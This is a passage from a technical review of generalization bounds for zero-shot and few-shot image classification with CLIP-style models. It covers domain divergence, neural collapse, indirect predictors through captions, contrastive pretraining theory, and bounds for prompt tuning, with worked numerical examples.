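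One can estimate the divergence from unlabelled examples by labelling every base example 0 and every new one 1, then training a classifier to separate them. If the best separator, drawn from the regions where two members of $H$ disagree, is wrong on 10% of each group, the divergence is $2(1-0.2) = 1.6$. Half of that is 0.8, so the bound is at least 80%. But this method requires new-class images, so the developer can't estimate even this term before they arrive.

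### Treating an image and a description as a pair

Base and new classes have different labels, so the spam-filter bound doesn't apply to them directly. Romera-Paredes and Torr (2015), in *An embarrassingly simple approach to zero-shot learning*, solve this with a classifier that takes an image and a class description together and predicts whether they match, because "match" and "no match" mean the same thing for base and new classes.

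Let $x$ be the image vector, $s$ the vector of attributes and $V$ a learned matrix. The score is $x^\top V s$. One can multiply every number in $x$ by every number in $s$ and put the products into one long vector, which turns the score into an ordinary linear classifier on pairs. For example, the image (2, 1) and the base description (1, 0, 1) give the pair

$$(2, 0, 2, 1, 0, 1)$$

With the new description (0, 1, 0), the same image gives

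$$(0, 2, 0, 0, 1, 0)$$

The photograph is the same in both pairs, but no position is non-zero in both. If all base descriptions resemble the first and all new ones resemble the second, training never uses the weights for positions 2 and 5. Reversing the signs of these weights would leave every base score unchanged but reverse the sign of every new score, which is the label swap again.

Romera-Paredes and Torr assume that base and new images come from the same distribution and examine two extremes. If the base and new descriptions are identical, the divergence is zero, and if the joint error is also zero, the bound becomes the usual one for a classifier tested on familiar data. If every base description is orthogonal to every new one, as in the example, the bound exceeds 100%. All real datasets lie between these extremes, where they leave open how the divergence depends on the descriptions.

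They acknowledge that their assumption about the images is favourable. New classes usually look different from base classes, which increases the divergence. Suppose a base-to-new detector labels 90% of base images and 15% of new images as base. If the family $H$ can express the same division, half the divergence is at least $0.90 - 0.15 = 0.75$. The images easiest to detect as new therefore give the weakest bound, even though the classifier may name their classes accurately.

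Estimating the divergence also takes a lot of data. For finite samples, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues add a term that depends on the number of unlabelled examples and the complexity of the classifier. Combining 512 image numbers with 85 attributes gives 43,520 numbers per pair. At that size, reducing the term to five percentage points would take more than ten billion pairs from each group.

### The joint error needs new-class labels

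Measuring the divergence exactly would still leave $\lambda$ unknown. In the label-swap example, the base error and the divergence are the same in both worlds, because neither depends on the labels of new images. The classifier's two error rates add up to one, so the two bounds must add up to at least one as well:

$$\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 \ge 1 - 2\varepsilon_B(h) - d_{H\Delta H}$$

If the base error is 5% and half the divergence is 10%, the right-hand side is 70%. The best joint error is then 35% or more in at least one of the worlds, and only labels for the new images could show which world it is.

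A developer can assume that $\lambda$ is small, which here means that one linear rule matches images to descriptions for both base and new classes. Romera-Paredes and Torr note that $\lambda$ is zero if the true rule belongs to the family. This assumption excludes one of the worlds, but the developer cannot confirm it from base data.

A developer also cannot replace this assumption with the common one that an image has the same label probabilities in training and testing. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues prove that the common assumption does not guarantee success when combined with only a small divergence or only a small joint error. In their example with alternating points, no point occurs in both training and testing, so the common assumption holds automatically for either labelling.

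Using artificial images moves the problem to another term of the bound. In *Continual Zero-Shot Learning through Semantically Guided Generative Random Walks*, Zhang, Janson and colleagues (2023) train a model on base images and on generated images of imagined classes. Their joint error involves only these images, so a developer can calculate it. But their bound also includes the difference between the model's error on generated images and its error on real new-class images. If those errors are 8% and 40%, the difference is 32 points, but calculating it requires knowing the 40%, which is the error the bound was supposed to limit.

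Researchers also use two other assumptions. One is that base and new classes are random draws from a single distribution of classes. The other is that pretraining covered the names of the new classes. *A Generalization Theory for Zero-Shot Prediction* (Mehta and Harchaoui, 2025) uses this second assumption to analyse models that predict a class indirectly through text.

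## What can be proved if classes are drawn from a common distribution?

Learning theory normally assumes that training and test images come from the same distribution, so that results on the training images are evidence about the test images. The same reasoning can apply to classes. Suppose a benchmark designer draws the base and new classes independently at random from the same large pool, then samples photographs of each class. The base classes are then a random sample of the pool, so a model's results on them are evidence about classes not yet drawn.

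If classes are drawn from a common distribution, the number of base classes is a sample size. The flower experiment used 816 tuning photographs, but they covered only 51 species, so its sample size for species was 51. Sampling error usually shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it would take about 204 species. More photographs of the same 51 species would not have this effect.

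### One task with many classes

In older theory, the sample consists of whole tasks. Jonathan Baxter's work from 2000 and a 2016 analysis by Maurer and colleagues both assume that a learner receives many related tasks, each with its own training data, and then faces another task from the same source. This assumption doesn't fit a developer who trains one network on one list of classes.

It also fits badly with few-shot benchmarks, in which a model gets a few labelled images of each new class. One of these, Mini-ImageNet, has 100 classes, of which 64 are base classes. Setlur, Li and Smith (2021) calculate in *Two Sides of Meta-Learning Evaluation* that these 64 give about 900 million ordered tasks of five classes each. But if a designer drew 1,000 such tasks independently from all 100 classes, the chance that a given class appeared in none of them would be less than one in 10²². Base and new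 tasks would then share nearly all their classes, whereas in the benchmark they share none.

In *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, Galanti, György and Hutter (2021) instead assume one training task whose classes are drawn at random. A random split of Mini-ImageNet's classes nearly meets this assumption.

### Tight clusters and nearest centres

Their analysis builds on neural collapse, a pattern Papyan and colleagues described in 2020. As a network trains on a classification task, the vectors of training images from the same class gather around their average, and the spread within each class becomes small compared with the distances between classes.

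Let $f(x)$ be the vector that the network computes for image $x$ just before its last layer. Let $\mu_i$ be the average vector of class $i$, its centre, and $\mathrm{Var}_i$ the average squared distance of the class's images from that centre. The class-distance normalised variance is

$$V_{ij} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_i}{\|\mu_i-\mu_j\|^2}$$

If images lie about one unit from their class's centre and the two centres are five units apart, $V$ is 1/25, or 0.04. This uses the definition from the group's 2022 paper. The 2021 version averages the two classes' variances.

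To recognise new classes, the developer estimates each class's centre by averaging the vectors of a few labelled images from that class. The nearest-class-centre rule then assigns each test image to the class with the closest centre. The labelled images show which name belongs to which class, so the label-swap argument does not apply.

A small $V$ guarantees few errors. Take two classes whose centres are known exactly and lie a distance $d$ apart. An image of class $i$ can be closer to the wrong centre only if it lies at least $d/2$ from its own. Chebyshev's inequality limits how often that happens:

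$$\Pr\big[\|f(x)-\mu_i\| \ge d/2\big] \le \frac{\mathrm{Var}_i}{(d/2)^2} = 4V_{ij}$$

With $V = 0.02$, the rule confuses at most 8% of the images of class $i$ with class $j$.

The true error can be much lower than the bound. If all images of a class lie one unit from its centre and the other centre is four units away, $V$ is 1/16 and the bound is 25%, but the rule makes no mistakes. Adding classes weakens the bound, because the rule can assign an image to any of the wrong centres. For $k$ classes the bound is $4(k-1)V$. With $V = 0.02$, this is 32% for five classes and 400% for 51. With 51 classes, $V$ would have to be below 0.005 for the bound to fall below 100% and tell us anything about the error.

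### From base images to new classes

The 2021 paper first bounds $V$ on new classes, then uses it to bound the error. This can give a useless bound even when the error is small. Suppose 99% of class pairs have $V = 0.01$, but the remaining 1% are nearly identical species with $V = 1{,}000$. The average $V$ is then about 10, which is too large to give a useful bound. With known centres, however, the average two-class error is at most about 5%, because the worst pairs can add at most one percentage point. With an infinite pool of classes, some centres must lie arbitrarily close together, and the average $V$ can be infinite.

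Galanti, György and Hutter (2022), in *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers*, avoid this problem by following the error itself from base classes to new ones. Let $m$ be the number of training images per base class, $n$ the number of labelled images per new class, and $l$ the number of base classes. The proof has four steps:

1. **Training images.** If $V$ is small on the training images, then centres estimated from only $n$ of them still classify the rest well. For two base classes, the average error is at most $(12 + 212/n)$ times the average $V$.
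2. **New images of base classes.** The error on unseen photographs of these classes can be higher. The allowance for this shrinks as $m$ grows.
3. **New classes.** The proof now treats each base class as one data point and compares the average error over pairs of base classes with the expected error over pairs of new ones. The allowance shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{l}$.
4. **Longer lists.** Multiplying by $k-1$ extends the result from two new classes to $k$.

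Step 3 is harder than for an ordinary average because the pairs share classes. With 64 base classes there are 4,032 ordered pairs, and replacing a single class changes 126 of them. The pairs come from only 64 independent draws, so the rate depends on $l$ and not on the number of pairs.

Steps 1 to 3 also replace the plain error count with a soft margin. An image counts as a full error if the wrong centre is closer, and as a partial error if the right centre is only slightly closer. The score then changes gradually when an image vector moves, as the proof requires.

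Without constants and logarithmic factors, the theorem is

$$\text{error on new classes} \;\lesssim\; (k-1)\left[\,\bar V + \frac{R\sqrt q}{\Lambda}\left(\frac{n^2}{\sqrt m} + \frac{1}{\sqrt l}\right)\right]$$

Here $\bar V$ is the average over pairs of base classes, measured on training images, and $q$ is the number of layers. $R$ is an upper limit on the length of any image vector, calculated from the network's weights and the largest input. $\Lambda$ is the smallest distance between two base-class centres. With high probability over the draw of base classes and their images, the bound holds for every network of the given shape at once, including the trained one.

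A developer can calculate every term on the right-hand side before any new-class images arrive, and has to assume only that the classes are independent draws from the same distribution.

The $n^2$ term makes the bound worse as the developer collects more images of the new classes. Galanti and colleagues attribute this to their method of proof, since more images should help.

### How large is the bound?

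They describe the result as the first transfer-learning bound that is not vacuous when new classes have only a few images, but they also call their bounds "typically loose". With the published constants, five new classes and five images of each, the factor in front of $\bar V$ is about 870, so $\bar V$ would have to be below 0.0012 for this term alone to stay under 100%.

The term for the number of classes is far larger. For a network with 28 layers and 256 output features, trained on 64 base classes, this term is more than 9,000 even with two new classes, if the class centres are as far apart as $R$ allows. An error rate cannot exceed 1, and bringing the term down to 1 would take about 30 billion base classes.

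The theorem shows that the error must eventually become small if a network's base clusters stay tight and its weights stay under control as the numbers of classes and images grow. It gives no usable limit on the error for any existing dataset.

### Training on five to 64 base classes

The predicted trend appears in experiments. Galanti and colleagues trained networks from scratch on 5, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 or 60 randomly chosen base classes, and in some runs on 64. They froze each network, fitted a linear classifier to a few labelled images of five new classes, and tested it on 100 images per class. They averaged the results over 100 tasks and 20 random starts.

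As the number of base classes increased, $V$ on the new classes fell and accuracy on them consistently rose. $V$ on the base classes tended to rise, because more classes are harder to learn. So the networks with the tightest base clusters were not the best on new classes. If every class contributed the same number of images, the runs with 60 classes also had 12 times as many training images as those with five, which probably explains part of the improvement.

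The table shows accuracy on new classes for their basic method in the main comparison. Guessing would give 20%.

| Dataset | Split of the classes | Base classes | One image per new class | Five images per new class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet | Random | 64 | 58.1% | 72.0% |
| CIFAR-FS | Random | 64 | 68.8% | 81.5% |
| FC-100 | By group of related classes | 60 | 45.0% | 57.2% |

These accuracies are much better than one would predict from $V$. In the experiments with up to 60 base classes, $V$ on the new classes levelled off above 1. At that level, Chebyshev's inequality gives an upper limit of more than 400% on the error for a single pair of classes.

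Training that tightens clusters on base classes can also worsen results on new ones. In the 2021 experiments, smaller learning rates tended to lower $V$ on base classes but raise it on new classes, and few-shot accuracy was generally worse. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports a similar result on the small image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10. Among versions of a network saved during training, those with more collapse did worse when transferred to other tasks.

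This is compatible with the theorem, whose guarantee is weak when $l$ is small. A network trained only to separate cats from lorries can send all cats to one point and all lorries to another. Its $V$ on the base classes is then zero, but two new breeds of cat may land on the same point. If they do, no number of labelled photographs could separate them.

Even for the base classes, the clusters are looser on unseen images than on training images. Kothapalli (2022), in the review *Neural Collapse*, notes that $V$ on Mini-ImageNet was about ten times as high for test images as for training ones. He also cites Kornblith and colleagues, who found that networks with more collapse on ImageNet tended to do worse on other datasets, including one of flowers. The theorem does not cover that case, because the new classes come from a different collection.

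### Measuring only the spread that matters

A classifier can do well even when $V$ is above 1, because $V$ measures spread in every direction, and only spread along the line between two centres can bring an image closer to the wrong centre. If the background of a photograph moves its vector at right angles to that line, $V$ rises but the classification stays the same.

Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, therefore use a directional version. If $u_{ij}$ is the unit vector from one centre to the other and $\Sigma_i$ the covariance matrix of class $i$, then

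$$\tilde V_{ij} = \frac{u_{ij}^\top \Sigma_i\, u_{ij}}{\|\mu_i-\mu_j\|^2}$$

They trained four kinds of network without labels. The directional measure fell from roughly 0.5–2 to roughly 0.03–0.12, while ordinary $V$ fell only modestly.

With known centres, the error for a pair is at most $4\tilde V$, and they prove that no smaller factor works for every distribution with the same variance. To see why, put a fraction $p$ of the images exactly halfway between the centres and the rest at a single point slightly behind their own centre, so that the average stays in place. The variance then gives

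$$p = \frac{4\tilde V}{1+4\tilde V}$$

For $\tilde V = 0.02$ this is 7.4%. All of these images are ties that the rule may get wrong, so the general limit of 8% is nearly exact for this distribution.

When the developer estimates the centres from $n$ images, the bound includes ordinary $V$ again, because an error in a centre can point in any direction. The next table gives the 2026 bound, and the 2025 bound it improves on, for two classes with a directional measure of 0.03. Each class has a total variance equal to the squared distance between the centres, and all its images lie about equally far from its centre.

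| Labelled images per class | 2025 bound | 2026 bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 968% | 437% |
| 100 | 305% | 47% |
| 400 | 163% | 20% |
| Unlimited | 24% | 12% |

Random guessing between two classes gives an error of 50%, so in this example the newer bound becomes informative at about 100 images per class. Luthra and colleagues found the same pattern with pretrained encoders, including CLIP, on random pairs of Mini-ImageNet classes. With a moderate number of labelled images, their bound fell below 50%, while the older bound stayed above it.

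The new theorem treats the classes as fixed and does not assume that they were drawn at random, but a developer has to measure $V$ and $\tilde V$ on the same classes whose error the theorem bounds. A developer with labelled images of those classes could test the classifier directly, so the bound is more useful for explaining few-shot accuracy than for predicting accuracy on future classes.

### Does the theory fit the base-to-new test?

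The base-to-new test provides no labelled images of new classes from which to compute their centres. The 2022 theorem requires at least one image per new class and at most $\sqrt m$. With the benchmark's $m = 16$ images per base class, it covers one to four images per new class.

CoOp does not change the image vectors, so $V$ stays the same, and a nearest-centre classifier built from a few photographs of the new flowers would be exactly as accurate after tuning as before. CoOp's 18-point loss on those flowers comes from its text vectors, which it uses in place of the theorem's image centres, so a bound on image clusters cannot account for it. The bound is more relevant to methods like MaPLe, which also tune the image side, but these still classify new classes by name.

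The assumption that classes are drawn at random is also doubtful. If the benchmark's halves were random draws, untuned CLIP would be equally likely to be more accurate on either half. It is more accurate on the new half in nine of the 11 datasets. Eleven coin tosses would give a result at least this lopsided, in either direction, 6.5% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the halves differ systematically.

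CIFAR-FS and FC-100 better show the effect of a non-random split, because both use the same 100 classes from CIFAR-100. CIFAR-FS divides them at random. FC-100 keeps related classes together, with 12 groups for training and four others for testing. Accuracy with one labelled image per new class was 68.8% on CIFAR-FS and 45.0% on FC-100. Part of this gap comes from FC-100's harder tasks. Any five of its new classes must include at least two from the same group, since they come from only four groups.

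Related classes also reduce the effective sample size. Suppose 50 aircraft models belong to ten families, and the models within a family look almost the same. The 50 classes then give little more information about an unfamiliar family than ten would, so $1/\sqrt l$ should be about 0.32 instead of 0.14. Fine-grained datasets such as Flowers102 and FGVCAircraft probably have this problem to some degree.

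Even when all its assumptions hold, the theorem limits only the average error over random sets of new classes. It gives no guarantee for the particular list of new species a developer has in mind. For example, an average error of 10% would allow one set in ten to have an error of 100%.

If the classes really are random draws, holding some of them out gives a far tighter limit than the theorem. Suppose a developer sets aside 100 of ImageNet's 500 base classes, trains on the other 400, and measures the error on 50 separate pairs of held-out classes. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent measurements, the expected error on a new pair is, with 95% confidence, at most

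$$\text{measured error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2\times 50}} \approx \text{measured error} + 0.17$$

A measured error of 5% would give a limit of about 22%. This is much tighter than the theorem's limit because it applies to one finished model, whereas the theorem has to hold for every network that training might have produced. The calculation does not depend on how the model classifies, so it also works for a classifier that uses only class names, provided the random draw includes the names. But it needs many separate tasks. A hundred held-out classes make 50 tasks of two classes each but only one task of 51 classes, which is too few to give a useful limit for a list as long as the one in the flower experiment.

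## What can be proved about classifying from class names alone?

The guarantees for randomly drawn classes all require labelled images, either of the new classes or of held-out classes used in their place. Untuned CLIP has learned only which images and texts occur together, and a developer then gives it a text for each class. A theory of this step has to explain how learning from image–caption pairs enables CLIP to recognise classes.

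An early attempt, *Understanding Transferable Representation Learning and Zero-shot Transfer in CLIP* (2023), showed that a network close to optimal on its training pairs aligns images with texts, and can then classify new images if the prompts are suitable. Mehta and Harchaoui object in *A Generalization Theory for Zero-Shot Prediction* that its error bound worsens as training batches grow, may stay above zero even if pretraining fully succeeds, and does not depend explicitly on the quality of the prompts. Their theory treats prompts as a separate source of error.

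### From image to caption to class

Let $x$ be an image, $z$ a caption and $y$ a class. With unlimited labelled images, a classifier could learn $P(y \mid x)$, the true probability of the class given the image. Mehta and Harchaoui call this the direct predictor. Zero-shot classification has no labelled images and estimates a different quantity, the indirect predictor:

$$\eta(y \mid x) = \sum_z Q(z \mid x)\,\rho(y \mid z)$$

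Here $Q(z \mid x)$ is the probability that the image has caption $z$ in the pretraining data, and $\rho(y \mid z)$ is the probability that the developer's prompts assign to class $y$ given that caption.

Suppose a photograph of a tulip has a 70% chance of being captioned "tulips in our garden" and a 30% chance of being captioned "a red flower". The prompts link the first caption to tulips with probability 1, and the second to tulips and poppies with probability 0.5 each. The indirect predictor then gives "tulip" a probability of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85.

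CLIP's rule is closely related, although CLIP does not write captions. Mehta and Harchaoui show that, for two equally common classes, choosing the one with the higher indirect probability amounts to comparing two inner products, each between the image's vector and the average vector of a class's prompts. This result requires vectors with enough dimensions, a rescaling of their coordinates, and prompts that resemble the pretraining captions.

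The direct and indirect predictors agree if two conditions hold. First, the image and the class must be conditionally independent given the caption, meaning that someone who knows the caption learns nothing more about the class by looking at the image. Then

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\,P(y \mid z, x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\,P(y \mid z)$$

Second, the prompts must attach the true class probabilities to each caption, so that $\rho(y \mid z) = P(y \mid z)$.

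### Residual dependence and prompt bias

Each condition can fail, and Mehta and Harchaoui's main theorem measures both failures. Up to a constant factor, the average squared difference between the direct and indirect predictors is at most

$$\text{residual dependence} + \text{prompt bias}$$

Residual dependence is the information about the class that the image contains and the caption omits. For a caption $z$, the theorem uses

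$$I(z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{P(x,y \mid z)}{P(x \mid z)\,P(y \mid z)} - 1\right)^2\right]$$

where the average draws an image and a class independently from those that occur with that caption. The residual dependence is the average of $I(z)$ over captions. In the flower example, suppose half the photographs captioned "a red flower" show tulips and half show poppies, and an expert can always tell which. The ratio is 2 when image and class match and 0 when they don't, so $I(z) = 1$. For "tulips in our garden" the class is certain from the caption, and $I(z) = 0$. If 30% of all photographs have the vaguer caption, the residual dependence is 0.3.

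Prompt bias is the error in the link between captions and classes:

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[(\rho(y \mid z) - P(y \mid z))^2\big]$$

ImageNet has two classes called "crane", one for the bird and one for the machine. Suppose some test photographs are captioned only "a crane", and half of them show the bird. If the prompts imply that 90% do, the squared error for these captions is 0.4² = 0.16. If these captions make up a fifth of the total and the prompts imply the correct proportions for the rest, the prompt bias is 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.032.

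The label-swap argument also applies to the second term, the prompt bias. Suppose captions mention only a flower's colour, and the prompts link red to ladoras and white to mirells. The prompt bias is 0 if those links are correct and 1 if the colours are swapped, although the pretraining data and the prompts are the same in both cases. Measuring either term exactly requires images of the new classes with both captions and labels.

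Residual dependence can also be much larger than the error it limits. If photographs of 51 equally common species are all captioned "a flower", and each species is recognisable from its photographs, then $I(z)$ is 50. The actual squared difference between the two probabilities for any one species averages 0.019 and can never exceed 1. The theorem is therefore more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for predicting an error rate.

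A real system adds estimation error because it learns from a finite number of pairs and prompts. Mehta and Harchaoui prove that one part of this error shrinks at a rate between $1/\sqrt N$ and $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of pretraining pairs, and another shrinks as the number of prompts grows. One of their two procedures also has an error term for prompts that differ from pretraining captions. The proofs cover kernel methods, a classical family of statistical estimators, not the neural networks in CLIP. They also assume that a test image would have the same distribution of captions as an identical image in the pretraining data.

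### Changing the captions and the prompts

To test the first term, Mehta and Harchaoui simulated a two-class problem in which "images" and "captions" were vectors drawn from Gaussian distributions. They varied how much the image revealed about the class beyond what the caption revealed, while keeping the relation between image and class fixed. As this residual dependence approached zero, the indirect predictor became as accurate as the direct one. Models trained with CLIP's loss and with VICReg, another method that learns from pairs, showed the same trend.

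To study prompt bias, they used ImageNet-Captions, which pairs ImageNet photographs from Flickr with their original captions. They drew three sets of 50 classes and replaced CLIP's usual templates with real captions of other photographs from each class. Such captions come from the true distribution, so they have no prompt bias. About ten captions per class were enough to outperform the 18 standard templates on three lightweight CLIP models, and accuracy kept rising up to about 100 captions per class. The largest gain was almost 15 percentage points.

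Ten captions did better than 18 templates, so the content of the texts must matter as well as their number. But the captions came with labelled photographs of the test classes, which a developer with only class names wouldn't have. A more realistic substitute is to have a language model write descriptions from each name, as Mehta and Harchaoui did with Llama 3. On the texture dataset DTD, top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct class is among the five highest scores) rose by nearly 20% for two of the models. On Flowers102, the single template "a photo of a …, a type of flower" often did better than the generated descriptions, so more elaborate prompts are apparently not always closer to the captions people write.

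### From pretraining loss to class probabilities

A second line of theory starts from the loss that CLIP minimises. Oko, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Theory of Contrastive Pre-training and Multimodal Generative AI*, use a known result about the best possible score for an image $x$ and a text $t$. If $a(x,t)$ is the similarity after division by the temperature, the loss is lowest when

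$$a(x,t) = \log\frac{P(x,t)}{P(x)\,P(t)} + \text{constant}$$

The ratio is how often an image and a caption occur together, divided by how often they would by chance. If a caption accompanies one image in 10,000 overall but has a 1% chance of accompanying a particular image, the ratio for that pair is 100.

To get from texts to classes, the theory represents each class $c$ as a probability distribution $D_c$ over texts. For tulips, $D_c$ would include "a photo of a tulip", "tulips in our garden" and every other text that goes with the class, each with its own probability. Bayes' rule then gives the predicted class probability

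$$P_a(c \mid x) = P(c)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}_{t \sim D_c}\, e^{a(x,t)}}{\mathbb{E}_t\, e^{a(x,t)}}$$

where the lower average runs over all texts. If tulips account for 0.1% of the data, and the average of $e^a$ over tulip texts is 900 times the average over all texts, the probability is 0.001 × 900 = 0.9.

Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Consistency and Generalization of Contrastive Representation Learning*, restate Oko and colleagues' guarantee for this setting and extend it. (Their printed formula has the probability of the text where Bayes' rule requires $P(c)$.) The guarantee measures error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum p \log(p/q)$, which is zero when two distributions are equal. With $L$ for the image-to-text part of the pretraining loss, in the usual units of cross-entropy, it is

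$$\mathbb{E}_x\, D\big(P(c \mid x)\,\|\,P_a(c \mid x)\big) \;\le\; L(a) - \min_{a'} L(a')$$

The right-hand side is the excess risk, the amount by which the model's loss exceeds the lowest loss that any score could achieve. The proof has three steps:

1. The score implies a distribution of captions for each image. The excess risk is exactly the average divergence between the true caption distribution and this one.
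2. If image and class are conditionally independent given the caption, multiplying by $P(c \mid t)$ and adding up over texts converts both caption distributions into class distributions.
3. Applying the same conversion to two distributions cannot increase the divergence between them.

The key assumption, in step 2, is zero residual dependence. It holds, for example, if every caption determines the class. But if all 51 species always have the caption "a flower", a model can reach zero excess risk and still be unable to tell them apart. The guarantee also assumes that the developer knows the correct text distribution $D_c$, which in Mehta and Harchaoui's terms means zero prompt bias. In practice, CLIP usually gets one template or a few dozen.

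A small divergence does limit the classifier's error rate. By Pinsker's inequality, if the average divergence is $D$, the error rate is at most $\sqrt{2D}$ above that of the best possible classifier. For $D = 0.02$, the difference is at most 20 percentage points.

The excess risk is hard to calculate because it depends on the lowest possible loss, which in turn depends on how much information images and captions share. A developer can easily measure the model's loss on held-out pairs, but a loss of 0.5 could mean that the model is poor or that many captions fit several images equally well.

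Li, Wei and colleagues instead bound the excess by theory. For $n$ image–text pairs and $m$ negative texts, which are the non-matching texts that training compares with each image, it is at most

$$\text{approximation error} + \tilde O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt n} + \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\right)$$

The approximation error is what remains when the network cannot represent the best score, and $\tilde O$ leaves out constants and logarithms. Many earlier bounds worsened as $m$ increased, although more negatives help in practice. Li, Wei and colleagues tested the new trend by training CLIP models on 6, 10 and 14 million pairs with different numbers of negatives. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet rose with $m$ and then levelled off.

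The constants are too large for the bound to be used numerically. One of them is $e^{4B/\tau}$, where $B$ is the largest possible similarity and $\tau$ is the temperature. With cosine similarity and CLIP's minimum temperature of 0.01, this is $e^{400}$, and the bound falls below 1 only with more than $10^{347}$ negative texts. Li, Wei and colleagues acknowledge the exponential factor and aim only to describe how the error scales.

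### A rare class can hide in the average

Even a very small excess risk would not protect every class, because it is an average over pretraining images. Suppose images of a new class make up a share $\pi$ of the pretraining data. Divergences are never negative, so the average over the class's own images can be as large as the whole excess divided by $\pi$:

$$\text{divergence on the class} \le \frac{\text{excess risk}}{\pi}$$

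The table below assumes an excess of 0.00005, which is $1/\sqrt n$ for CLIP's 400 million pairs with all constants set to one and no other errors. This is therefore far more favourable than the real bound.

| Share of pretraining images | Number of images | Largest average divergence on the class | Largest extra error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 million | 0.005 | 10 points |
| 0.1% | 400,000 | 0.05 | 32 points |
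| 0.01% | 40,000 | 0.5 | No useful limit |
| 0.0001% | 400 | 50 | No useful limit |

Few flower species or aircraft models are likely to make up even 0.01% of the images on the internet. For a class that never occurs in pretraining, $\pi$ is zero and the theorem gives no limit. CLIP recognises some rare classes well, but the theorem cannot explain why.

Mehta and Harchaoui treat the same problem as a mismatch between pretraining and test images. One of their two approaches assumes that no image is more than a certain factor more common in the test than in pretraining, and the estimation error can grow by that factor. For a species that makes up one in 51 test images and one in a million pretraining images, the factor is about 20,000.

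Li, Wei and colleagues also prove a bound for retrieval that does not need conditional independence. The probability that a matching text scores higher than a randomly chosen non-matching one is at most $\sqrt{2 \times \text{excess risk}}$ below its best possible value, with excess risk again in cross-entropy units. But scoring the correct text above a random one is much easier than scoring it above the names of 50 similar flowers. If one text in 10,000 names a closely related species, a model that scores all of those texts above the correct one lowers its retrieval score for that image by only 0.0001.

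### A name as extra images

In the Gaussian model of Bensaid and colleagues, a class name counts as $\kappa = \sigma^2/s^2$ extra images, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the class's images around their centre $m$ and $s^2$ is the variance of the name's vector $t$ around $m$. (They write $\tau^2$ for $s^2$, but $\tau$ is the temperature here.) The derivation assumes that every position of the centre is equally likely before any evidence.

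Given $n$ labelled images $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with average $\bar x$, the log-probability of a centre is, apart from a constant,

$$-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|x_i - m\|^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{2s^2}\|t - m\|^2$$

At the most probable centre the derivative is zero:

$$\frac{n(\bar x - m)}{\sigma^2} + \frac{t - m}{s^2} = 0$$

Multiplying by $\sigma^2$ and solving for $m$ gives the weighted average

$$\hat m = \frac{n\bar x + \kappa t}{n + \kappa}$$

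The posterior distribution is itself Gaussian, so its peak is also its mean.

With $\kappa = 4$ and 16 images per base class, the name has 20% of the weight for a base class and all of it for a new one. Suppose the name's vector lies five units from the true centre for both classes, and the average of the base images is exactly at the base class's true centre. The estimated centre is then one unit off for the base class and five units off for the new one.

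The remaining uncertainty about the centre has variance $\sigma^2/(n+\kappa)$ in each direction, which is $\sigma^2/20$ for the base class and $\sigma^2/4$ for the new one. Errors in the estimated centre add up across 512 dimensions. If the centres of two classes are $5\sigma$ apart, assigning images to the nearest centre misclassifies about 0.6% of them when the centres are known exactly. Under the model, this rises to about 8% with 16 images and a name for each class, and about 24% with names alone.

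These figures do not bound the error on new classes, because they depend on $s^2$ and on the distance between the new centres, and a developer cannot measure either without images of those classes. The assumption that a name falls near its own class's centre also rules out the swapped world of the ladoras and mirells.

### What the Gaussian model leaves out

Bensaid and colleagues measured $\kappa$ by trying different weights for the name and keeping the one with the best validation accuracy. The best value was 4 for CLIP and SigLIP, and 8 for PE-Core. It was 1 for an image encoder trained without text. Other researchers had later attached a text encoder to that model using only 12 million captions.

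A larger $\kappa$ does not always mean better recognition of new classes. $\kappa$ is a ratio, so it rises both when names become more accurate and when images of the same class become more scattered. If an improved encoder halved both variances and kept the centres as far apart as before, $\kappa$ would stay at 4 but accuracy on new classes would rise.

A single $\kappa$ also hides differences between classes. The name "tulip" probably locates its class well, but the designation of an aircraft variant may hardly locate its class at all.

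In the model, the name errors of different classes are also independent, so images of base classes contain no information about where a new class lies, and tuning on them could not improve the new class's vector. Real errors can be partly shared. If all the names in a satellite dataset are off in roughly the same direction, a developer could estimate that shift from the base classes and correct the new names too. Bensaid and colleagues remove one such shift before applying the model. CLIP tends to place images and texts in different regions of the space, so they subtract the average image vector from the images and the average name vector from the names. For new classes without images, a developer would have to use the image average from the base classes, which works only if the two groups have similar averages.

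Finally, real image vectors scatter more in some directions than in others. An error in the name's position, like the spread of images, matters mainly if it points towards a similar species, but $s^2$ counts errors in all directions equally.

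## Do the bounds for prompt tuning limit the transfer gap?

The theories of CLIP's pretraining describe an untuned model, so they don't guarantee how a tuned prompt will perform on classes not used in tuning. Four papers from 2023 to 2026 prove results about chosen or tuned prompts, but none bounds the error on new classes using only what is known before labelled images of those classes arrive. They therefore don't bound the transfer gap either. A developer with unlabelled images can still get a weaker guarantee, an upper bound on the accuracy lost through tuning.

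### A bound for the classes used in training

Suppose a developer tries many prompts on the base images and keeps the best. Its error on those images is probably too flattering, because the developer chose the prompt for its score on them. A standard theorem limits this effect by counting the candidates. If $\Theta$ is the set of all prompts the developer could have chosen and $n$ is the number of independent training images, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every prompt $\theta$ in the set satisfies

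$$R(\theta) \le r(\theta) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln|\Theta| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $r$ is the error on the training images and $R$ is the expected error on further images from the same distribution. The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to each prompt and adds up the probabilities of failure.

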